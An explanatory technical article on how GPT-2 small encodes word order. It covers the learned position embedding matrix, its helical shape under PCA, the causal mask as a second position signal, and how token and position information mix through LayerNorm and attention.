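# Learned Position Embeddings and Position Mechanisms in GPT-2 Small

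## How GPT-2 small takes in word order

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. It is a transformer, a neural network that takes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at every place in the row, a probability for each token that might come next. Those probabilities should depend on the order of the tokens as well as their identity, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but call for different continuations. GPT-2 small supplies order by storing a vector (a list of 768 numbers) for each of the 1,024 places in its input and adding it to the vector for the token at that place. Training produced these position vectors along with the rest of the network, and researchers have since tried to work out what shape they took and which parts of the network use them.

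### The model and its input

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced the GPT-2 family, describes a small model with 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and an input limit of 1,024 tokens, twice that of the earlier GPT. Each layer consists of an attention block, which carries information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes the vector at each position separately. Each attention block has 12 heads that work in parallel, according to the configuration in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, for a total of 144.

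Counting here starts at 0. Layers, and the heads within each layer, run from 0 to 11, and L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4. Positions run from 0 to 1,023. Researchers usually put GPT-2's end-of-text marker in front of a prompt to match the training data. With the example prompt "Hello my name is Adam", from Adam Yedidia's forum post *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), this puts the marker at position 0, "Hello" at position 1 and "Adam" at position 5.

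If t_i is the token at position i, the vector that enters the first layer is

x_i = W_E[t_i] + W_pos[i]

The matrix W_E has one row per vocabulary item, the token embedding, and W_pos has one row per position, the position embedding. W_E contains roughly 38.6 million numbers and W_pos contains 786,432. The model adds the token and position embeddings together. Token embeddings mostly lie outside the few directions along which position embeddings vary, which reduces the risk that different pairs of token and position give nearly the same sum. Yedidia found that the position embeddings trace a helix in those directions.

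The sum x_i is the starting value of the residual stream at position i. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) uses the term "residual stream" for the vector that every block reads from and adds its output to. A block's output stays in the stream unless a later block writes something that cancels it. The position embedding persists in the same way, so it is available to layer 7 as well as to layer 0, though by layer 7 it is mixed with the outputs of all the earlier blocks.

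Blocks do not read the stream raw. Before each one comes LayerNorm, which takes the 768 numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned offset:

LN(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β

The block works on this normalised copy, while the stream itself keeps its original size.

### Attention without position information

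An attention head uses three learned matrices to turn the normalised vector at each position into a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. The attention score for query position i and key position j is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). The causal mask sets this score to minus infinity for every later position (j > i). The softmax function then turns the scores for position i into weights that sum to 1, which are positive for j ≤ i and zero for later positions. The head sums the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers, which are added to the residual stream at position i.

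Without the position embeddings and the causal mask, each attention score would depend only on the contents of the two vectors being compared. The order of the terms in a weighted sum doesn't affect the result, so shuffling the input would shuffle the outputs in the same way without changing their values. This property is called permutation equivariance. The MLP blocks would not change it, because they process each position separately, and neither would extra layers.

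The mask breaks the symmetry, although for a given final token this takes two layers. Suppose a model with the mask but no position embeddings processes "dog bites man." and "man bites dog." At the full stop, a first-layer head draws on the same four tokens in both sentences and gives the same output. But the first-layer output at "man" differs, because "man" can attend to "dog" and "bites" in the first sentence and only to itself in the second. A second-layer head at the full stop therefore receives different vectors in the two sentences. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, credit Tsai and colleagues (2019) with showing that causal attention lacks the equivariance of unmasked attention.

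### One attention score in four parts

With position embeddings present, a first-layer score has a useful structure. Leave LayerNorm out for now. Write e_i for the token embedding at position i, p_i for the position embedding there, and M for the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K, which combines the head's query and key matrices. Then

8 × score(i, j) = (e_i + p_i)ᵀ M (e_j + p_j)

and multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. The first word in each name below refers to the query side and the second to the key side.

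| Part | Expression | What fixes its value | Possible values per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| position–position | p_iᵀ M p_j | the two positions | about 525,000 under the mask |
| position–token | p_iᵀ M e_j | query position and key token | about 51 million |
| token–position | e_iᵀ M p_j | query token and key position | about 51 million |
| token–token | e_iᵀ M e_j | the two tokens | about 2.5 billion |

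The position–position part is the same for every text, so one can compute it from the weights without running a prompt. A head in which it dominates will show the same attention pattern whatever the text. A head that always attends to the previous token would be an example. The token–token part does not depend on position and could, for instance, raise the weight of names when the query token is a verb. A token–position term would make a particular query token attend more to early positions, whatever tokens are there. A position–token term would make a particular key token receive more attention from late queries than from early ones.

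Softmax exponentiates the scores, so parts that add in the score multiply in the weight. If the position–position part contributes 5 less to one key's score than to another's, it shrinks the first key's weight relative to the second's by a factor of about 150. The two keys then get equal weight only if the token parts contribute 5 more to the first key's score than to the second's.

Elhage and colleagues mostly left position out of their equations, but remarked that for standard position embeddings the one-layer algebra amounts to multiplying the query-key matrix by those embeddings. Their own models used position embeddings that affect the queries and keys. In GPT-2 small, the position embedding is added to the residual stream, so it also affects the values, and a head can copy position information from one token to another.

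LayerNorm spoils the neatness of the split. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain γ do no harm, because both are linear and can go into M. The division is the trouble. Each side of the product has to be divided by the standard deviation of its own sum, so the score becomes

score(i, j) = (the four parts) / (8 σ_i σ_j)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of the 768 numbers in e_i + p_i and so depends on the token and the position together. On the query side this matters little: σ_i is common to the whole row and makes the attention sharper or flatter without changing the ranking of the keys. On the key side σ_j differs from one key to the next. A token with a large embedding has a large σ_j, and this shrinks the position–position part at that place along with the rest. The supposedly fixed table of position scores then changes somewhat with the text, and anyone who wants a single table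 for a head has to pick a typical σ and accept an approximation. The offset β and the heads' own bias vectors add a few more terms. Those that depend only on the query cancel in softmax, while those that depend only on the key stay.

After layer 0, there is no such clean split, even approximately, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, which have already combined token and position information.

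### The causal mask as a second source of position

Yedidia's post goes too far in calling the position embedding matrix "the only way" for the transformer to tell where in the prompt a token stood, as the example of the dog and the man shows. The mask can supply a count as well as a difference between two orders.

If an attention head gives the same score to every token it can attend to, each token gets weight 1/n at position n − 1, because there are n such tokens, counting the current one. The first token's value vector may have a component that the others lack, which could come from the end-of-text marker or from the position embedding for position 0, an outlier among the 1,024. In that case, the head's output along that direction is proportional to 1/n, and a later layer can recover n from it.

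The signal is strong near the start and weak further on. With n = 10 the first token gets weight 0.1, and with n = 11 it gets 0.0909, a difference of 0.0091. With n = 500 and n = 501 the weights are 0.002 and 0.001996, a difference of 0.000004, which is nearly 2,300 times smaller. In general, the weights for neighbouring values of n differ by 1/(n(n + 1)), so the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n², and the later layer has to read it out of a vector that also holds much other content. This makes it easy to tell position 9 from position 499 but nearly impossible to tell position 499 from position 500. W_pos has no such built-in decay, since it has a separate row for every position.

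### Transformers trained without position embeddings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn to use the position information in the causal mask when they have no other source. They trained language models from scratch with and without an added position signal and compared their perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts held-out text. The models closest to GPT-2 small had 125 million parameters, inputs of 1,024 tokens and GPT-2's own tokenizer. Among these, the model without position embeddings reached a perplexity of 22.15, against 22.04 for one with learned position embeddings. At 1.3 billion parameters, the figures were 13.10 and 13.05. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens, did clearly better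 than both at the smaller size, with 19.94.

The models still learned position. Haviv and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict a token's position from its vector after each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but it was fairly accurate within four layers. By the middle of the network, it was about as accurate as a probe on the model with learned embeddings. Its predictions were good early in the sequence and less precise later, as expected from a 1/n signal. Shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11, so the models' predictions relied on token order.

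Their explanation was that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. They could test this with a masked language model, which fills in blanks using text on both sides and has no causal mask. Without position embeddings, this model failed, with a perplexity of 147.18 compared with 4.06 for its counterpart with learned embeddings.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that the count appears even before training and needs no special first token. They fed random vectors to an untrained transformer with GPT-2 small's dimensions. At the usual starting weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so every head averages almost evenly over the tokens available to it. An average of many independent random vectors is smaller than an average of few, so the variance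 of the attention output falls with position and is about 0.094/m at the m-th token. This signal partly survives LayerNorm because the attention output is first added to the token's own vector, whose size is the same at every position, so the proportions of the mixture change with m. In a model they trained on web text, the lowest layer still followed the predicted curve closely, but the higher layers departed from it.

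Later work by Zuo and colleagues found that vector size alone does not reliably indicate position in trained models; in one of their examples, the order of the sizes had reversed by the last layer. They point instead to the vectors' directions, which the same averaging also affects. Averages at neighbouring positions include almost all the same vectors, so they point in similar directions, and the similarity falls with distance. In small six-layer models trained on tasks such as reversing a string of digits, this ordering was at chance level in the token embeddings and held for 80 to 95 per cent of pairs after one layer, but the inputs were only 9 to 22 tokens long. For equal-weight averages over unrelated vectors, the similarity between the n-th average and the next is √(n/(n + 1)), or 0.953 at n = 10 and 0.999 at n = 500, so neighbouring positions again become hard to tell apart far from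 the start.

None of these experiments used GPT-2 small. They show that the causal mask is enough for a model with no other source of position information. A model with W_pos receives an exact position at layer 0, so it may have gained little from also learning to count positions using the mask. Still, before attributing a particular behaviour in GPT-2 small to W_pos, researchers need to consider whether the mask explains it instead, especially near the start of the text.

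### An old design that is still under study

Few developers would build a model this way now. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls rotary position embeddings the most common strategy for standard attention. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists them for PaLM, LLaMA and Gemma, and lists learned position embeddings only for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The rotary method turns each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. It adds nothing to the residual stream, so findings about W_pos do not carry over directly to these models, but the argument about the mask does.

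Researchers still often study GPT-2 small because it is small enough to analyse head by head, yet it predicts ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues argued for starting with the simplest models and working upward, and GPT-2 small is a natural next step from the one- and two-layer networks they analysed. It is also convenient for studying position because the explicit position signal starts out in a single matrix, which anyone can download and plot.

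## The helix formed by the 1,024 position vectors

*GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, an unrefereed forum post by Yedidia, shows that the 1,024 position embeddings learned in training form a helix. The post starts by imagining how an engineer might fill in W_pos by hand, storing the position in a single column (0 in the row for position 0, 1 in the next row and so on) and leaving the other 767 columns to the token embeddings. The position embeddings would then lie on a straight line.

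### From 768 dimensions to three

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the average vector, picks the direction with the largest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the largest remaining variance, and so on. If two or three directions hold nearly all the variance, a plot along those directions loses little information.

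Yedidia ran PCA on the rows of W_pos. The first three components explained about 90 per cent of the variance, and the rows plotted in those three dimensions formed a helix, with the early positions at one end and the late ones at the other. He left out position 0, which always falls far from the rest and which attention heads treat in a special way. Position 1,023 is also off the helix, and he has no explanation for it.

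The early end of the coil looked frayed. Dropping the first 100 rows and repeating the analysis on the remaining 924 removed the fraying and substantially raised the three components' share of the variance. A third analysis, of the first 100 positions alone, showed them widely spaced. PCA finds new directions for each set of rows, so the plots have different axes. GPT-2 small therefore separates its early positions more sharply than its later ones and uses extra directions to do so. A position estimate based on counting the tokens visible under the causal mask would also be most precise for these early positions.

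Yedidia credits other people with noticing parts of the pattern earlier. A Reddit user noticed that many columns of W_pos look something like a sine wave when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the cosine similarity between rows, which compares only their directions, rises and falls periodically. A helix would produce both effects. Each column is a fixed mixture of the helix's three coordinates, so it traces a wave with a slope added.

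A distinct cluster of columns in the position embedding matrix varies strongly with position, while the rest stay close to zero. The columns in this cluster are only roughly sinusoidal, and some look more like triangle waves. A triangle wave combines a main sine wave with faster ones, so an exact helix is a simplification even for the columns that fit it best.

### Nine versions of GPT-2

The software library TransformerLens includes nine GPT-2 models, four trained by OpenAI and five by Stanford. Yedidia plotted the position vectors of all nine and found a clear helix in eight. The curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, was only slightly helical, and he could not explain why.

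Three components held more of the variance in OpenAI's models than in Stanford's. The Stanford helices were shakier and had more loops. Dropping the first 100 positions changed them very little, so the special treatment of early positions may be specific to OpenAI's training. Stanford trained on OpenWebText, a public dataset, while OpenAI used a private one. Yedidia knew of no other difference in the training, but did not claim that the data caused the extra loops.

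The recurrence rules out an accident of one training run. A comparison with other model families needs more care. One commenter on the post reported that Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M spread position over all their dimensions, but another reader pointed out that those models use rotary embeddings and have no matrix like W_pos.

### Dot products on a helix

To see what a helix would let an attention head compute, place position i at

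p_i = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci)

where r is the radius, ω is the angle turned per position and c is the climb per position. A full turn takes 2π/ω positions. The dot product of two such vectors is

p_i · p_j = r² cos ωi cos ωj + r² sin ωi sin ωj + c² ij

and the standard formula for the cosine of a difference reduces this to

p_i · p_j = r² cos(ω(i − j)) + c² ij

The circular part of the helix contributes a term that depends only on the distance between the two positions. The climb contributes a term that depends on where they are. The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sinusoidal embeddings, which consist of many circles turning at different speeds with no climb, so their dot product depends on distance alone, as *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes. On a helix the dot product changes when both positions move along by the same amount, but the gap between the points does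 not:

|p_i − p_j|² = 2r²(1 − cos(ω(i − j))) + c²(i − j)²

Now suppose a head should attend k tokens back, whatever the current position. Take the circular part alone and call it u_i = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi). The matrix

R_k = [cos ωk, sin ωk; −sin ωk, cos ωk]

(a semicolon separates its two rows) turns u_i back through the angle ωk, so that R_k u_i = u_{i−k}. Its entries contain k but not i, so the same matrix works at position 20 and at position 900. If the head's query and key weights apply this rotation, the position–position part of its attention score becomes

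(R_k u_i) · u_j = r² cos(ω(i − k − j))

This is largest when j = i − k. Different heads could use different values of k. *CAPE* (2021), a paper on position embeddings, describes the same property in fixed sinusoidal embeddings, where multiplying any position's vector m times by the same matrix moves it along by m places.

The cosine reaches the same maximum one full turn earlier, but the helix's climb can break the tie. If the head's query has a constant component b along the axis, it adds bcj to the score, which equals bci − bc(i − j). The term bci is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. The term −bc(i − j) is a penalty proportional to distance, as in ALiBi, so the key on the nearer turn scores higher.

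Making the attention sharp is a bigger difficulty. If a turn takes N positions, the cosine one step away from its maximum has dropped by only 1 − cos ω, or about 2π²/N². For N = 500 the drop is 0.00008. To give the right token e times (about 2.7 times) the weight of its neighbour, the head would have to multiply the cosine by nearly 12,700. Halving the length of a turn makes the drop four times as large, so the extra loops in the Stanford models would help. To single out the previous token, a head in GPT-2 small has to magnify very small differences on the main circle or use some of the variance outside it.

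### Proposed reasons for the shape

Yedidia says it is unexplained why GPT-2 expresses position this way. He mentions Neel Nanda's finding that a network trained on modular arithmetic also learned trigonometric functions, but says the similarity could be a coincidence, since modular arithmetic is periodic and positions in a text are not. Readers of the post offered several other explanations without running experiments, but the algebra can partly test them.

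A head could not single out the token three places back if the position vectors lay on a straight line. Stepping back along a line is also a fixed operation, but the head compares the shifted query with each key by a dot product. If both vary linearly with position, then for a given query the score is a linear function of the key's position j. Over the positions 0 to i, a linear function is either flat or has its maximum at one end, so the head could favour only the current token or the first one. To favour the token three places back, the score has to rise and then fall as j increases, which requires some curvature in the keys.

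Another suggestion was that the model has to fit a long curve into a small space. Suppose neighbouring positions need to be one unit apart. On a straight line, the end positions would be about 512 units from the centre. A circle holds the same 1,024 points with a radius of 163, and a coil of four turns needs a radius of about 41, plus enough climb to keep the turns apart. Nobody has identified what keeps the vectors small. It could be a penalty on large weights during training, but a reader who asked about this got no answer. The argument also doesn't explain why the vectors form a helix with one main circle, since a curve in 768 dimensions can curl in many planes at once.

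LayerNorm could favor circles over a line, though it doesn't make a line impossible. It rescales every vector to a fixed size before a block uses it. If it acted on the position embeddings alone, all points on the same side of a line through the origin would become identical, because they differ only in length. Points on a circle around the origin would stay distinct, because they differ in direction. But LayerNorm acts on the sum of the position and token embeddings, so moving along the line still changes the direction of the sum, though by less and less as the position embedding comes to dominate. Positions on a line would therefore be distinguishable but unevenly spaced, with the far ones crowded together, and no single rotation would move all of them back by one place.

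The explanation from translation symmetry starts from the fact that common phrases and other short patterns can occur anywhere in the input, so a model benefits from an operation for "one token back" that works the same way everywhere. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street analyzes this requirement for encodings that transform queries and keys, as rotary embeddings do. It assumes that the transformation is linear, varies continuously with position and depends only on relative distance. Every solution then has the form e^(tG) for some fixed matrix G, and can combine rotation, exponential growth or decay, and terms that grow as a power of the distance, such as a linear increase.

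GPT-2's position embeddings are vectors added to the token embeddings, so the result applies to them only by analogy. If one fixed matrix turns each position's vector into the next, the sequence can again combine exponential growth or decay, rotation and linear increase. Exponential growth or decay over 1,024 positions would make the vectors enormous at one end or negligible at the other, unless the rate were tiny. That leaves rotation and linear increase, which together make a helix.

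I find no comparable derivation for the other two proposals, but the symmetry argument has gaps too.

The symmetry argument does not determine the number of circles or their speed. GPT-2 small also departs from the symmetry at both ends of the input, where the early position vectors are widely spaced and the vector for position 1,023 is an outlier.

### PCA and smooth data

A more basic objection is that PCA tends to find waves in any smooth series. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this problem in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis". Shinn showed that signals which change smoothly, or which are shifted copies of one another, yield oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Neuroscientists often record signals of this kind. Dyer and Kording add that plots of one leading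 component against another often have shapes that seem meaningful.

The principal components of the position vectors follow from their Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of vectors. If each entry depends only on the distance between the two positions, the components are sine and cosine waves, apart from effects at the ends, no matter how the entries vary with distance. Park (2024) derives a similar link between principal components and Fourier analysis in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, for physical systems that look the same from every point of a lattice.

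Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, prove a version for transformers. They work with the positional basis, their term for the average residual-stream vector at each position, taken over many texts, minus the overall average. At the input this is nearly the same as W_pos with its mean removed, because the token embeddings average out to about the same vector everywhere. Let G be the Gram matrix of these vectors for T positions, with each vector scaled to length 1, and let F be a matrix whose columns are k slow cosine waves. Their Theorem 1 states that for some k × k matrix B,

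(1/T) ‖G − FB(FB)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8k)^m × max |Δ^(m,m) G̃|

The left side measures how badly mixtures of the k waves reproduce G. On the right, G̃ is G extended by reflection to avoid jumps at the edges. Δ^(m,m) takes differences between neighbouring entries m times in each direction, so the largest difference is small when the table is smooth. With m = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter. A few slow waves are therefore enough to approximate a smooth table.

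GPT-2 fits this description closely. Song and Zhong applied a cosine transform to the Gram matrix for inputs of 512 tokens and found that the components up to the third-lowest frequency held 95.4 per cent of its energy, and those up to the tenth held 99.7 per cent. GPT-2's learned embeddings differ from the fixed sinusoidal embeddings of 2017, which are less concentrated in the low frequencies and whose Gram matrix has a spiky diagonal where GPT-2's is smooth.

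A random walk shows how much of the helix plot could come from PCA. If each vector equals the previous one plus a random step in 768 dimensions, the walk contains no oscillation, but its principal components are cosine waves that complete half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on over its length. The k-th component accounts for about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61, 15 and 7 per cent for the first three. These total 83 per cent, so 90 per cent for W_pos is unremarkable. Examining the components separately would be more informative, because a helix with several turns should have two components of similar variance that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. The random walk's components have different frequencies and rapidly shrinking variances.

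The objection also applies to the plots in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* by Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025). They reduced GPT-2's vectors to six components, plotted all 15 pairs and saw a clear pattern in every one, which they took as a sign that the structure has many dimensions. But a smooth curve should also give orderly waves in the fourth, fifth and sixth components. Their vectors were averages of residual-stream vectors over 128 passages from old books and over the middle layers, rather than rows of W_pos, and they ran PCA without subtracting the mean. The paper names the model as GPT-2 Large but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11, which matches GPT-2 small. The same procedure gave a shapeless cloud in the later components of LLaMA, which uses rotary embeddings, so averaging alone does not guarantee the pattern.

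Some of the evidence for oscillation does not depend on PCA. The sine-like columns and the periodic cosine similarity are both visible in the raw matrix. In a random walk that starts at the origin, the similarity between positions i and j (with i < j) is about √(i/j), which falls steadily as j grows, but in GPT-2 it falls and then rises again. The smoothness is also a real result of training, since nothing in the architecture ties row 500 of W_pos to row 501. The objection does rule out inferring a three-dimensional mechanism from a neat three-dimensional plot. The model need not use the three leading components as separate parts, and the remaining tenth of the variance need not be noise.

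A direct test would be to delete everything outside the three components and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. A reader of Yedidia's post asked whether a model could learn only three coordinates for each position and compute the full 768 from them. Yedidia thought it could, but expected it to perform slightly worse.

### Models without a regular oscillation

If a helix were the only good way to learn position, other models with learned position embeddings should have one too. In the blog post *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) compared the cosine similarities between position embeddings in several model families, including OPT (trained on general text), Galactica (academic papers) and CodeParrot (Python code).

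| Model | Cosine similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI's four sizes | strong, regular oscillation |
| OPT 350M | oscillation much like GPT-2's |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | no regular oscillation |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | oscillation |
| Galactica 6.7B | close to a simple decline |
| CodeParrot 110M | oscillation, but in a different pattern from GPT-2 small's |
| GPT-2 small retrained on neuroscience articles | weak decline to about 450 tokens, then below zero and back to zero |

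GPT-2 XL oscillates here, although its helix was weak in Yedidia's plot. Its waves may be spread over more than three components, which a three-dimensional plot would not show.

The OPT models are the hardest to fit into any simple explanation. The 350M model oscillates but the next smaller and next larger models do not, so size cannot explain the difference. The general type of training text cannot explain it either, since all the models shared it. The retrained GPT-2 models count against explanations that rely on the architecture. Luo and Love trained models with GPT-2 small's design, including LayerNorm, on text in forward, backward and permuted order, but none developed the strong oscillation of the original. LayerNorm and a shortage of space may make a helix more likely, but they evidently don't guarantee one.

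Luo and Love ask whether the oscillations in GPT-2 and OPT 350M are useful or are artefacts of training. They doubt that the oscillations reflect the structure of text, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They also suggest that periodicity may help a model distinguish distant positions. This is true insofar as the similarity keeps changing with distance instead of settling at zero, but periodicity also makes positions a full turn apart more similar, so the model needs something else to distinguish them.

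A smaller experiment is consistent with the OPT results. In *What do learned positional embeddings look like?* (Halvdansson, 2025), a 12-layer model with 89 million parameters learned embeddings for 256 positions from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Individual columns did not look like sine waves, but neighbouring positions had similar vectors, and the similarity fell as positions got further apart. Halvdansson notes that for vectors of length 1, a high dot product is equivalent to a small gap, since |u_n − u_m|² = 2(1 − u_n · u_m). The model was trained for only two passes through its data, so it may not show what longer training would produce.

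Even smoothness depends on the task. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to add numbers written as digits, where moving one place to the left multiplies a digit's value by ten. The Gram matrix of its positional basis had visible breaks, and the ten lowest frequencies explained about half of its energy, compared with more than 99 per cent in GPT-2. The breaks remained when they replaced the learned embeddings with rotary ones. A shift of one place usually matters much less in ordinary prose, which may be why the language models learned similar vectors for neighbouring positions even where they did not learn a helix.

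## How position and token information share one vector

The first attention block receives only the sum of the position and token embeddings. The more their directions overlap, the harder it is for the block to respond to one without interference from the other.

### Nearly separate directions

A singular value decomposition works like PCA without subtracting the mean, so it ranks directions by how large a matrix's rows are along them. About 30 of the 768 directions capture W_pos very well. W_E spreads over many more, as expected for 50,257 vectors that differ in many ways.

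One can then measure how much of each of the 768 directions of W_E lies within the span of the 30 position directions. The overlap runs from 0 to 1, and a random direction would score about 30/768, or 0.04. The high scores fall mostly among the directions where the token embeddings are weakest, so training put most of the position signal where it interferes least with the tokens. This evidence is informal, but repeating the measurement takes only the two downloaded matrices. The strongest token directions also overlap slightly with the position directions. This might be because both matrices have large means, though that is a guess. Their leading directions would then lie close to those means, which need not be at right angles to each other.

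The separation is also visible in the raw columns. The strongest position directions are concentrated on about 40 of the 768 columns. If the token embeddings were zero in those columns, adding the two vectors would be the same as writing them side by side. Orthogonality doesn't require this concentration, since orthogonal directions can be spread over all the columns. LayerNorm's gain multiplies each column separately, which distinguishes columns from other directions and could explain the concentration, but nobody has shown that it does.

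The first layer's weights show the same division. Its query and key matrices align closely with both the top few position directions and the strong token directions. Its MLP input weights align with the strong token directions but only weakly with the position directions. Position could still affect the MLP, because the position embeddings are about as long as the token embeddings.

*Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025), a short, unrefereed forum post, gives 0.15 as the largest cosine between any token embedding and any position embedding. Even that value comes from a glitch token, a vocabulary item that hardly occurred in the training text. But random directions in 768 dimensions also have small cosines, typically about 0.04 in magnitude, and the largest among 51 million independent random pairs would be about 0.2. The position embeddings'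 overlap with the weakest token directions is better evidence that training kept token and position embeddings apart.

### How LayerNorm mixes them

LayerNorm divides the sum by its standard deviation, which for a centred vector is proportional to its length. Apart from constants, the token's part of the result is

e / |e + p|

where e is the token embedding and p the position embedding. The position therefore affects how strongly the token comes through. If e and p are orthogonal, |e + p| = √(|e|² + |p|²). Take a token of length 3. At a position whose embedding has length 3.3, the sum has length √(9 + 10.89) = 4.46. At a position with length 3.5 it is √(9 + 12.25) = 4.61. The same token enters the attention block about 3 per cent weaker at the second position.

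The effect stays small because most position embeddings have similar lengths. Gibson plotted these lengths for GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation after about the first 100 positions. Gibson suggests that stable lengths help the model by limiting this kind of mixing, but no experiment shows that this is why training produced them.

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) report in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that the variance of the position embeddings is constant for most positions, but exceptionally high at position 0 and very low at position 1,023. They suspect that the last vector is undertrained, which would explain why it also lies off the helix. Under the causal mask, the vector for position 1,023 can only affect the prediction made at that position. If the training texts were 1,024 tokens long, that prediction had no next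 token to be scored against, so training did not correct the vector.

The token and position vectors are not exactly orthogonal, but treating them as if they were usually causes only a small error. Var(e + p) equals Var(e) + Var(p) + 2Cov(e, p). Kamoda and colleagues found that the average size of the covariance was 46 times smaller than the average token variance, so the last term is typically about 4 per cent of the token variance. With the lengths used above, that changes the standard deviation of e + p by about 1 per cent.

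Changing the token affects the position signal more than changing the position affects the token signal. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) reports that, at a fixed position, the length of the sum varies by about 20 per cent either way from token to token. For a position embedding of length 3.4, replacing a token of length 3 with one of length 4 increases the sum's length from 4.53 to 5.25 and weakens the position part by 14 per cent relative to the sum. Kamoda and colleagues found that rarer tokens tend to have larger variances (a rank correlation of −0.63 with frequency), so the position signal should generally be weaker at a rare word than at a common one.

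In the same paper, Gibson tests whether a head's keys can still be written as a token part plus a position part. For a query at position n, the approximation is

key_i ≈ √768 (e_i + p_n)W_K / |e_i + p_n| + √768 (p_i − p_n)W_K / √(|p_i|² + C²)

where C is the midpoint of the range of token lengths. The first term gives every token the query's own position embedding, so for a given n it depends only on which token stands at i. The second depends only on positions. Its denominator ignores the differences between tokens, which is where the error of up to 20 per cent comes in, but p_i − p_n is close to zero when i is near n. The approximation is therefore best for nearby keys, which receive most of the attention in most first-layer heads.

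On 100 passages from OpenWebText, the approximation typically moved about 5 per cent of a head's attention to the wrong positions. The test covered six first-layer heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) that spread their attention widely. The approximation might be less accurate for heads that depend on sharp differences between neighbouring keys.

### Mixed terms in the first layer's scores

Position and token embeddings that are orthogonal can still interact inside an attention head. The attention score contains the mixed terms p_iᵀ M e_j and e_iᵀ M p_j, which can be nonzero because the matrix M can map a position direction onto a token direction. Whether these terms are small therefore depends on the heads' weights as well as the embeddings.

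Kamoda and colleagues wrote each attention score in layer 0 as the sum of six terms, the four parts described earlier plus two from the query's bias vector, one of which depends on the key's token and the other on its position. They removed each term in turn, recomputed the attention weights and measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical. Removing either of the mixed terms, which pair a token with a position, changed the weights less than removing any of the other four. A score in layer 0 is therefore roughly a function of the two tokens plus a function of the two positions.

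### Splitting the stream in later layers

No later layer has separate token and position matrices to compare. Song and Zhong instead estimate the parts by averaging, much as a statistician does in a two-way analysis of variance. For the residual-stream vector h at position t of text c, they write

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions, and pos_t is the positional basis vector introduced earlier with the helix. The context vector ctx_c is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual resid_{c,t} is what remains after subtracting the other three terms.

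For GPT-2 small they used 6,400 sequences of 512 tokens, so their results cover only the first half of the model's context window. They left out the first token because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the measurements. On OpenWebText, averaged over layers, the positional basis had an estimated rank of 11.4 and a relative norm of 0.84, and its cosine with the context vectors was 0.05. The rank and relative norm vary considerably across layers.

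| Layers completed | Estimated rank | Stable rank | Relative norm, OpenWebText | Relative norm, GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.05 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 13 | 1.88 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.91 | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.96 | 0.841 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.02 | 0.631 | 0.386 |
| 11 | 9 | 2.24 | 0.480 | 0.303 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.49 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

The relative norm compares only the strongest direction of the positional basis with the strongest direction of the whole centred stream. It does not measure position's share of the total variance, although Song and Zhong take it as a sign that position accounts for a significant proportion of the vectors. If position had a variance of 5 along one direction, and token differences had a total variance of 10 spread evenly over 750 directions, the relative norm would be 0.999, but position would supply only a third of the variance.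 On web text, the values near 1 through the first eight layers mean that position dominates the strongest direction in the stream. On code, position stops dominating that direction after far fewer layers.

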